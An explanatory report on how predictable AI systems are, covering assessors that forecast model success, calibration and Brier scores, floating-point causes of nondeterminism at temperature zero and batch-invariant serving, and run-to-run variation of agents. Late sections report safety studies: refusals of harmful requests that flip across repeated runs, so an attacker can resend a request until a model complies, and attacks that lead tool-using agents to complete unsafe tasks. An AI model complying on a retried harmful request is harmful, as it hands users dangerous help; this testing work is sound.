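Here $\mathcal{F}_b$ is the family of predictors that someone can build within a budget $b$, and $S$ is a penalty that grows as the forecast gets further from the actual result $v$. The formula averages the penalty over the cases that arise, then takes the predictor with the lowest average. $\mathbb{Q}$ is therefore the error that remains when the best affordable predictor has done its work. (Liability law asks a related question when it considers whether a diligent person could have foreseen a harm.)

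The paper's six imaginary self-driving systems have equal averages and show why the family of predictors matters. A predictor limited to one fact about each trip can predict the first two systems, using the bends in the road for one and the fog for the other. The next two require a predictor that can use both facts, and even that predictor fails on the last two.

Suppose the first system completes 95% of trips on straight roads and 30% on winding ones, and makes equally many of each. If the penalty is the squared error, a passenger who always forecasts the average of 62.5% will have an average penalty of 0.234. A passenger who checks the map and forecasts 95% or 30% accordingly will have an average penalty of 0.129.

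More computation can eliminate the prediction error. For the last bit of a cryptographic hash, $\mathbb{Q}$ is 0 for someone who can run the function and 0.25 for someone who can only read the input and so has to forecast 50% every time.

$\mathbb{Q}$ is also 0 for a system that always fails, so nobody should choose a system on predictability alone. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends finding the conditions in which a system predictably works and using it only in those conditions. In one of the paper's examples, researchers trained a small separate model to forecast whether versions of GPT-3 would succeed at reformatting data. Refusing every task with a forecast chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers.

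### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A system can also predict its own success by stating how confident it is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) grades these predictions in three ways.

The first is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the rate of success. If $c$ is the confidence and $Y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, a perfectly calibrated system satisfies $\Pr(Y=1 \mid c=p) = p$ for every confidence level $p$ that it uses. For example, it completes 80% of the tasks for which its stated confidence is 80%. To measure calibration error, Rabanser and colleagues group tasks with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

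Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every success above every failure gives 1.

The Brier score is the mean squared error of the forecasts:

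$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - Y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and both poor calibration and poor discrimination raise it. The table compares three forecasters on the same 100 tasks, of which the system completes 70.

| Forecast | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every task | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 99% for the 70 successes, 90% for the 30 failures | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
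| 90% for 60 tasks (54 succeed), 40% for the other 40 (16 succeed) | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The second is badly overconfident about the failures and has the worst Brier score, but a user who noticed the pattern could reject every answer given less than 95% and never see a wrong one. Real models can also be poorly calibrated yet useful in this way, though to a lesser degree. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' probability estimates for individual cases were typically poorly calibrated. In many tasks, the estimates were still useful for deciding when not to rely on the model, because it was more accurate when its estimates were more extreme.

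*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a standard way to split the Brier score into parts:

$$\text{BS} = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + \bar{Y}(1-\bar{Y})$$

The calibration error here is the average squared gap, and resolution measures how far the success rates of the confidence groups spread around the overall rate $\bar{Y}$. The last term depends only on $\bar{Y}$ and is 0.21 for all three forecasters. The third forecaster has no calibration error and a resolution of 0.06, so its score is 0.15.

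### Two systems that succeed 70% of the time

Suppose that system A succeeds with probability 0.7 on every run, whatever the input. System B is deterministic. It always succeeds on 70% of inputs and always fails on the other 30%, in no pattern that anyone has noticed. A user who forecasts 0.7 every time gets the same Brier score for both:

$$0.7 \times (0.7-1)^2 + 0.3 \times (0.7-0)^2 = 0.21$$

For system A, 0.7 is the best possible forecast, even for a user who studies the input. For system B, the score of 0.21 is due entirely to what the user doesn't know. If the user discovers that B succeeds on 90% of short documents and 40% of long ones, and 60% of the documents are short, the forecasts become those in the table's last row and the score falls to 0.15. A user who could identify every failing input would score 0.

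Real systems usually combine the two. If $q(x)$ is the chance of success on input $x$, and $\bar q$ is its average over all inputs, then

$$\bar q(1-\bar q) = \mathbb{E}\big[q(x)(1-q(x))\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big[q(x)\big]$$

The first term on the right is the irreducible (aleatory) part, which remains even for someone who knows everything about the input. The second is the reducible (epistemic) part, which comes from differences between inputs. For A the two terms are 0.21 and 0, and for B they are 0 and 0.21. The division depends on where the system boundary is drawn, because a tester who controlled A's random seed could in principle predict A's outputs too.

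A tester who runs each system once on 100 different inputs will see about 70 successes from both and won't be able to tell them apart, but they call for different next steps. A doesn't fail on any particular kind of input, so searching for one is a waste of time. If someone can recognise a wrong answer, it is better to run A again, because three independent attempts will include at least one success 97% of the time. Retrying doesn't help with B, so the tester should look for features that its failures share. The tester can also keep a list of inputs that work with B, which stays valid until the configuration changes.

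B's 70% rate also depends on the mix of inputs used to measure it, while A's rate is the same for any set of inputs. If customers start sending only long documents, B's rate falls to 40%.

### How well do predictors do in practice?

People seem to be poor at forecasting which questions a language model will get right. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which people's forecasts for GPT-4 were barely better than guessing. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model it tested was overconfident when asked to estimate its own chance of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting it. Newer Claude models tended to be less overconfident, while the GPT and Llama models showed no trend. The study had to exclude step-by-step reasoning from this test because a reasoning model could solve the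 whole task while making its forecast.

Another option is an assessor, a separate model that learns from past results to forecast a system's success. PredictaBoard is a benchmark that scores a language model and an assessor as a pair. The assessor may use the question and the model's internal state after the model reads it, but not the answer. Pacchiardi and colleagues reject the questions with the lowest forecasts and measure the largest share a user can keep while at least 80%, 90% or 95% of the remaining answers are right. A less accurate model can score higher on this measure if its assessor is better at predicting its mistakes.

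One study paired each of 41 models with 12 simple assessors, which predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, making 492 pairs. The assessors were trained on part of MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Most performed close to chance, and only a few had an AUROC near 0.7. The best pairs could keep a good share of the questions while getting 80% of those right, but this was a weak test because the best model got 75% right without rejecting any. The share dropped sharply when the required accuracy was 90%, and above 95% it was close to zero for every pair. Results were worse on an unfamiliar set of reasoning problems.

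These assessors saw only a numerical summary of each question's text. Since $\mathbb{Q}$ is the error of the best feasible predictor, the errors of a few simple predictors only set an upper limit on it. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) gave their assessor more useful information by having a language model rate 16,108 questions on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the social sciences, and on how hard the answer was to guess. For each of 15 models, the assessor learned which combinations of demands led to failure.

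This assessor's average AUROC was 0.84, with a calibration error of only 0.01. The AUROC fell to 0.81 on kinds of task missing from the training data and to 0.75 on new benchmarks. Forecasting a model's average accuracy for every question would give 0.5. Comparisons with PredictaBoard need care because an assessor that used only a summary of the text also reached 0.81 on Zhou and colleagues' familiar tasks. This is probably because their 63 tasks vary widely, which makes easy tasks simple to tell from hard ones. The ratings helped most on unfamiliar tasks, where the text-only assessor fell to 0.74.

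Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of this work, reports about 88% accuracy for forecasts about GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That is close to the AUROC values of 0.88 and 0.87 that Zhou and colleagues give for these models. If the 88% figure is also an AUROC, it does not mean that 88% of the forecasts were right.

Better models are not necessarily easier to predict. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained simple predictors on models' internal states just before they began to answer. When the open model GPT-OSS-20B switched from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUROC of a linear predictor fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible predictor fell only from 0.79 to 0.76, which means much of the information was still there but harder to extract. However, the flexible predictor did worse than the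 linear one when the target was the success rate over several attempts.

### Which attempt will fail?

Several research groups have tried to predict, partway through an AI agent's run, whether it will fail, and published AUROC values are often between 0.85 and 0.94. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how a predictor can reach such a value without looking at what the agent does.

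Their example has two programming tasks, each attempted ten times. The agent solves the easy one nine times and the hard one once. A predictor gives every attempt at the easy task a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the hard task a 90% risk. Pairing each of the 10 failures with each of the 10 successes makes 100 pairs. The predictor ranks 81 correctly, because the failure is on the hard task and the success on the easy one. In another 18, both attempts are at the same task, so they tie and count as half each, adding 9. It ranks the last pair wrongly, because the failure is on the easy task and the success on the hard one. The AUROC is therefore 0.90 overall, but 0.5 among attempts at the same task.

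Real data sets are even more lopsided, because more than 99.9% of the pairs compare attempts at different tasks or by different models. In 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models, a predictor given only each model's failure rate on each task had an AUROC of 0.945. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared attempts by the same model at the same task, predictors that used the agent's steps had an AUROC of 0.52 after two turns and 0.65 after twenty. In another set of 67,074 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder, these predictors were still no better than chance after twenty turns.

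*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in 147,002 coding runs, though some of these are the same Qwen3-Coder runs. Between 71% and 82% of the variation in success was between tasks, so these agents were more like system B than system A. A task's past success rate predicted results with an AUROC of 0.97. But 20,000 tokens into the work, even a language model trained for the purpose did no better than chance at predicting which attempt at a given task would fail (AUROC 0.50). A better predictor may find an early sign of failure, or the outcome may depend on random choices the agent has not yet made.

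An operator can therefore use an agent's record to decide which tasks to give it, but has little basis for stopping a particular attempt early. Srinivasan and colleagues replayed the runs under limits on total tokens. In 216 of 224 combinations of settings, letting the agent continue solved more tasks at lower cost than stopping and restarting it. New tasks have no such record. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' predictors, which used only the task description and the name of the software project, reached an AUROC of about 0.6.

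## Why do identical requests get different answers with random sampling turned off?

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting that turns off random sampling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. The most common text appeared only 78 times. Many developers assume that this setting makes a model deterministic, and Cohere's documentation page *Temperature* says it "will always yield the same output".

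All 1,000 texts began with the same 102 tokens, ending "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and the other 8 with "New York City". Those 8 can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct texts, so most of the texts diverged later, among the 992. The model drew no random numbers, and the differences came from rounding.

### Why the order of addition matters

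Language models calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 2, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, 1,000 + 2 is 1,002, which rounds to 1,000. Adding each 4 gives 1,004, which also rounds to 1,000, so the total is 1,000. If the computer adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair again gives 1,000, but the second gives 8. Their sum, 1,008, rounds to 1,010, which is the exact answer.

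Most language models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format with no value between 1 and about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds either of them to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1 after each addition, so the total is 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven decimal digits, both orders give the same result here, though some other sums still differ in the last digit.

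### The common explanation

Rounding explains why the order of addition matters, but not why that order would change from one run to the next. The usual explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also give, is that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most models run, divide a sum among many cores. If each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, an operation called an atomic add, the order depends on which cores finish first.

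Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for inference, which means running a trained model. When the company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit, even though the GPU used floating-point numbers and many cores. Inference programs rarely need atomic adds. There are usually enough separate sums for each core to work on its own, and when a core would otherwise be idle, the software can split a sum and combine the parts in a fixed order with little loss of speed.

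Other measurements support this. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that inference on NVIDIA's GPUs was deterministic under fixed conditions, even between different cards of the same model. Jones's control experiment with chaotic loops had the same result. In training, however, atomic adds are a common source of nondeterminism, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open model.

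### Deterministic for the server but not for the user

Thinking Machines Lab makes four statements about kernels and the forward pass that seem to contradict each other but are all true. A kernel is a small program that a GPU runs for a single operation, such as multiplying two matrices. The forward pass is one run through all the model's layers.

| What runs | What counts as the input | Deterministic? |
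|---|---|---|
| Some GPU kernels, such as those with atomic adds | The numbers the kernel receives | No |
| The kernels in a language model's forward pass | The numbers the kernel receives | Yes |
| A server's forward pass | All the requests in the batch | Yes |
| The service, as one user sees it | That user's request | No |

The last two rows describe the same computation with different system boundaries. For the company that runs the server, every customer's requests are part of the input $x$. For a single customer, the other customers' requests are part of $z$, the circumstances that she neither controls nor records. The company could in principle reproduce its answers by logging every request and replaying them in the same batches. The customer cannot do this because she doesn't know who else was using the service.

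### How other people's requests change a word

A GPU must read the model's weights from memory for every token it generates, which is slow. A server therefore processes several requests in a batch, so that each read of the weights serves all of them. Requests join and leave the batch between tokens, and its size rises and falls with traffic.

The batch size affects how the software divides the work. With many requests, each core can calculate whole sums by itself. With few, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores. In the three-digit example, a busy server might add all four numbers on one core and get 1,000, while a quiet server adds two numbers on each of two cores and gets 1,010.

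Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, describe further ways the batch can change the arithmetic. Server software chooses a kernel based on the number of tokens in the batch, and two kernels that calculate the same sum can round it differently. If the server has cached the beginning of a conversation, it may also group the numbers differently than if it processed the whole conversation at once. But *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* found that some batch sizes share the same order of addition and give identical results, so not every change in traffic has an effect.

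A rounding difference changes the text only when two words are nearly tied, as "covers" and "excludes" were for the insurer's chatbot. Yuan and colleagues show a real case in which the same model reached the same point in the same text under two hardware setups. In one, it gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two texts diverged at this word. The probabilities imply that the gap between the two words' scores was 0.125 in the first setup and almost zero in the second. BF16 can store scores between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125, so a single rounding step may have been enough to change the word.

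### How often a near-tie flips

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such cases are. The researchers ran three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three types of NVIDIA GPU with sampling off. Different types of GPU add numbers in different orders, as a server does at different batch sizes. For each token, the researchers compared the leading token's margin over the runner-up with how much that margin shifted between GPUs.

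The margin was usually large, with a median between 4 and 19 depending on the model. But about 1% of tokens had a margin below 0.1, and about one in 10,000 had a margin below 0.001. For small values, the share of tokens with a margin below $m$ was roughly $\rho m$, with $\rho$ between 0.06 and 0.17. A token flips only if the shift is larger than the margin and goes against the leader, which half of the shifts do. If the typical shift is $\Delta$, the chance $p$ that a token flips and the chance that a text of $L$ tokens diverges somewhere are therefore about

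$$p \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\Delta, \qquad P(\text{divergence}) = 1-(1-p)^L$$

In BF16 the median shift was 0.063. With $\rho = 0.1$, this gives about one flip every 300 tokens and a 96% chance that a 1,000-token text diverges. In FP32 the median shift between two of the GPU types was about 0.00002, and the chance falls to 0.1%. These figures are rough because the full calculation typically predicted one and a half times as much divergence as the researchers observed. In their BF16 tests, 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark, produced different texts on at least two of the three GPU types.

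The formula also shows that higher precision makes flips rarer but never eliminates them. Making the shift ten times smaller makes flips ten times rarer. Preventing them completely requires adding the numbers in the same order, with the same arithmetic.

### How to fix the order

A server is batch-invariant if the result of a request does not depend on how many other requests the server processes at the same time. Most operations in a language model treat each number separately and so have this property. To make a server batch-invariant, Thinking Machines Lab had to change the three operations that add numbers together.

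Normalisation rescales a list of numbers by their typical size, which requires adding up their squares. The simplest solution is to have one core calculate the whole sum for each token, even when the batch is small and other cores are idle. A small batch finishes quickly anyway, so the slowdown may be acceptable.

The fastest kernel for matrix multiplication depends on the batch size. GPUs also have special instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers, and each instruction may add them in a different order. Thinking Machines Lab used one kernel configuration for all sizes, which was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's own library, with a large slowdown at very small batch sizes.

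Attention, the operation through which each token draws on the earlier text, is the hardest to fix. It adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens, and when the text is long, the software has to split the sum between cores. The software normally chooses the number of pieces and makes them equal, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250 on a quiet server and two of 500 on a busy one. Thinking Machines Lab kept the size of the pieces constant instead. With a size of 256, the same 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

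The pieces must also start in the same places whether or not part of the text is in the cache. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and the server has 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If the kernel handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the first and two for the second. If it handles all 128 tokens together, it needs four. Thinking Machines Lab therefore puts the new tokens into the cache before the calculation starts, so that the blocks are always the same.

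With these changes, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

Fixing the kernels is not enough if another part of the server still depends on the batch. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes an example in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. SGLang reads long prompts in chunks of up to 8,192 tokens. If two customers each send 6,000 tokens, the first prompt leaves room for 2,192 tokens of the second, so the length of the first prompt affects where SGLang cuts the second. The developers changed the program to cut prompts only at multiples of the fixed piece size. *Vosti* (2026) likewise treats determinism as a property of the kernels, the scheduler and the cache together.

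### What determinism costs

Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short replies from an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. The ordinary server took 26 seconds, and the first deterministic version took 55. A better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than the ordinary server. Less than a month later, LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode and recommended using it mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

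Determinism may also slow down requests from customers who don't need it. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test with eleven requests in one batch. When one of them required a deterministic answer, the server had to use the slower kernels for all eleven, and total output per second fell by 56%. The LLM-42 system instead generates text with ordinary kernels, checks it with a fixed order of addition, and redoes any tokens that differ. *CoRun* (2026) pads every batch to the same size so that the ordinary kernels don't change their behaviour. The developers of DeepSeek-V4 wrote their own batch-invariant kernels and report minimal overhead.

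Xin and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, testing SGLang and vLLM, another open-source server program, with models of 30 and 70 billion parameters. The programs' own deterministic modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the ordinary modes. The largest slowdowns occurred on overloaded servers. In two comparisons in which no mode was overloaded, the deterministic modes still took at least twice as long as Detent, Xin and colleagues' own system.

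Detent takes only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as an ordinary server. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and only the choice between them depends on the batch, so Detent makes that choice in advance, after measuring which kernels are fastest for the expected traffic. If the traffic changes, the choice may be a poor one. In the worst case, settings tuned for short chats took more than four times as long on long documents as settings tuned for those documents.

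Whether this is worthwhile depends on which aspects of the output have to stay the same. Xin and colleagues ran 1,319 school mathematics problems on an ordinary SGLang server at three levels of load. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33, and accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Changes in safety behaviour seem to be even rarer. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* estimates that batching genuinely changed a model's behaviour in 0.16% of cases. On 55 cases chosen because their labels had changed before, an ordinary vLLM server reproduced 22 of the changes, and a batch-invariant one reproduced none.

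AI developers also want identical arithmetic for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by training on its own answers. One program often generates the answers while another does the training, and if the two round differently, they calculate different probabilities for the same answer. In experiments by Thinking Machines Lab and by Xin and colleagues, training collapsed with this mismatch uncorrected and ran smoothly when the two programs' probabilities matched to the last bit.

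### Different hardware and higher precision

Batch invariance removes the effect of other customers' requests, but a different GPU can still give a different answer. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with sampling off in 12 setups, combining two types of GPU (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), either two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table shows how much the results varied between setups on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Accuracy figures are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column is the standard deviation of answer length in tokens, averaged over the problems.

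| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 119 |

The two DeepSeek models reason at length before answering, and their outputs varied much more than those of the other two models. A longer text has more places where a token can change, and Yuan and colleagues found that the two most likely tokens often had almost equal probabilities in the reasoning models. FP16, a 16-bit format that is more precise than BF16, usually reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

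The 9.2 points are equivalent to only about three AIME problems, since each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point in BF16, even though more than 90% of its responses differed between setups. A single score on a small benchmark can therefore depend noticeably on the hardware.

These measurements do not depend on Yuan and colleagues' view that thread timing sets the order of addition. The measurements compared different setups, and changing the GPU or batch size changes the order of addition even if every kernel is deterministic.

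Running the models entirely in FP32 removed nearly all the variation but took about twice the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before using them. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the texts diverged. They recommend that researchers who can do many runs leave sampling on and report the average with error bars.

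LayerCast shrinks the rounding differences but lets the order of addition vary, so it cannot guarantee identical texts. When Cooper, Jeong and colleagues tested it on three types of GPU, the texts still diverged on up to 0.5% of the problems. Their alternative, ReproFuse, fixes the order of addition in the matrix multiplications and avoids the GPU's specialised matrix units, whose undocumented rounding differs between GPU generations. It produced identical texts across all three types in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, the texts diverged on one problem because of an attention kernel that ReproFuse does not replace.

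The same researchers found a cause of variation unrelated to hardware. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so when a series of tests continued into the next day, the GPUs no longer received the same prompt. As a result, up to 37.6% of the problems appeared to show a hardware effect. The tester had recorded the question but not the full text sent to the model.

### What providers offered in late 2026

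Neither of the two open-source server programs is deterministic by default. vLLM's *Reproducibility* explains that the developers give up reproducibility for speed. An operator can switch on a batch-invariant mode, which was still in beta according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*. Even then, the developers promise the same results only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM. An update to the server can therefore change an answer even when the model and the prompt stay the same.

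Both programs also let users set a seed, which fixes the random numbers used in sampling but not the token probabilities. Suppose the random number is 0.5, and the software picks "covers" if the number is below that token's probability. If rounding moves the probability from 0.5001 to 0.4999, the same seed gives a different word. A seed therefore guarantees the same text only if the rest of the calculation is also identical. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a mode that combines seeds with batch-invariant kernels, which should make replies repeatable at any temperature. Xin and colleagues found that seeded replies in this mode still changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used temperature zero or top-p, but stayed the same when every request used ordinary temperature sampling.

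Commercial providers promise less. OpenAI's earlier guide, *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, told developers that outputs would "mostly be identical" if they used the same seed and settings and the "system fingerprint" matched. The fingerprint is a code that identifies the configuration of OpenAI's servers. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warned that some variation was still common even when the seed and fingerprint matched. By late 2026, OpenAI had deprecated the seed and the fingerprint, meaning developers should stop relying on them, and its reference pages still carried the warning "Determinism is not guaranteed."

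Some providers have withdrawn the temperature setting. Anthropic used to warn developers that even at temperature zero the results "will not be fully deterministic". Its Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 models reject any temperature other than the default, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests that set a temperature can also fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. Google has ignored the setting since Gemini 3.6 Flash, according to company documentation cited in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (2026). Users of these models cannot turn sampling off, so when a repeated request gets a different reply, they cannot tell from the replies alone whether sampling or rounding caused the difference.

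## How much do answers vary between runs, and do better models vary less?

If an airline's AI agent (a model that can use tools such as the booking database) receives the same refund request twice, the two runs can differ in at least six ways. How much the agent seems to vary depends on which of these differences the tester measures.

| What the tester compares | Example of a difference |
|---|---|
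| Characters | One reply begins "Hello" and the other "Hi" |
| Meaning | Only one reply mentions that refunds take ten days |
| Final answer | One run refunds $200 and the other $180 |
| Pass or fail | One run follows the refund policy and the other breaks it |
| Actions | One run checks the customer's identity before opening the booking, the other afterwards |
| Cost | One run makes three database queries and the other makes forty |

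Agreement on one of these is weak evidence of agreement on the others. If the correct refund is $150, the runs that paid $200 and $180 gave different answers, but both failed. Two runs can also reach the same correct answer through different actions and at very different cost.

### Older models set to be deterministic

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on each of eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They used online services, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. They then counted the questions on which all ten runs produced exactly the same text, and those on which all ten gave the same answer once a program had extracted it from the text. These are some of the results for prompts that included worked examples:

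| Model and task | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, navigation puzzles | 46% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 0% | 50% | 69% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 76% | 89% | 38% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, college mathematics | 0% | 7% | 31.5% |

Atil and colleagues found that, on some tasks, a model's accuracy differed by up to 15 points between its best and worst of ten runs. They also report a gap of about 70 points between the score a model would get if a question counted as correct when any of the ten runs got it right and the score it would get if all ten had to. For Mixtral on college mathematics, these scores were 75% and 3%. Many individual answers changed between runs, but most of the changes cancelled out in each run's total.

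GPT-4o was much better at college mathematics than GPT-3.5 Turbo but also much less consistent. Reply length may explain this. Across all the tests, runs agreed less when replies were longer, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were probably short, since they were so often identical word for word. With worked examples in the prompt, more accurate models were generally more consistent.

When Atil and colleagues ran the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, it was deterministic. This fits the explanation that variation at temperature zero comes from how servers process requests.

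### Do newer models still vary?

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports a similar test of four more recent models working as agents. Each model answered 20 questions five times, and the researchers counted the different sequences of actions it took. At temperature zero, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the same actions every time, while Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3 different sequences per question. GPT-5 averaged 1.4 at temperature zero and 1.6 at 0.7. The temperature setting may have had no effect on GPT-5, because OpenAI's GPT-5 models do not support it, according to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026).

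A test with more runs did find variation at temperature zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose the better of two models' replies to each of 50 prompts, and repeated this ten times. The verdict was the same in all ten runs for 40 prompts. For the other ten prompts, two runs picked at random disagreed about a third of the time. The same model came out ahead overall in every run, so the variation mattered only to someone who relied on a single verdict.

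Students graded by an AI system rely on a single verdict. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), researchers had several OpenAI models grade the same homework from 23 students five times. GPT-4.1 gave 15 of the students the same total every time, and no student's total varied by more than one point. The newer GPT-5 gave only three students the same total every time, and one student's total varied by five points. GPT-4.1 can run at temperature zero, but GPT-5 could run only at 1 or above, so GPT-5 might not be less consistent at the same setting. Upgrading can still make a service less consistent if the new model no longer lets users turn sampling off.

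### Refusals that change between runs

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and often test this by sending each request once. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, repeating each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. Across the five runs at a single temperature, the range was 5% to 12% at temperature 0 and 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

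Some of these changes came from the labelling. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same reply five times at temperature zero, yet the judge labelled the identical replies differently in nine cases. The boundary between refusal and partial help was also vague. On average, 24.9% of requests changed label in the full test, but 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial help as a refusal. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* estimated genuine changes from batching at 0.16% after checking the apparent changes. It also found that the effect differed greatly between models, and that compressing a model's weights affected safety much more than batching did.

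In Larsen's closer study of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, most of the variation was in borderline requests. Of the 112 requests that mentioned copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. An average refusal rate doesn't show this difference, which matters because an attacker can repeat a request until the model complies. Larsen estimates that the median number of attempts needed was two for requests that got full help at least once. That group includes requests that the models usually answered, so two attempts would not normally be enough to overcome a firm refusal.

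Newer models fail less often, but repeated runs still expose more failures. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tested attacks meant to make tool-using agents complete unsafe tasks, and counted an attack as successful if it worked in at least one run. Against GPT-4o, 23% of attacks succeeded in a single run and 51% in at least one of ten. For the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3% and 11%. Its ten-run figure would have been 3% if the same attacks had worked every time, and 26% if every attack had an independent 3% chance of working in each run. The actual figure lies between the two, which suggests that some attacks work only occasionally and that a single run misses most of them.

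### Fifteen agents on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, whose measures of calibration and discrimination appeared earlier, ran the broadest study of how agents vary. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24.

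Rabanser and colleagues had each agent attempt every task five times, at temperature zero if the model allowed it. They also had GPT-4o reword each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations such as "w/" for "with". In other tests, they made tools fail or changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A language model then checked the record of the run for rule violations, such as refunding too much.

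They turned the results into twelve scores between 0 and 1, with 1 the best. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives these values:

| Score | What it measures | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail | 0.83 |
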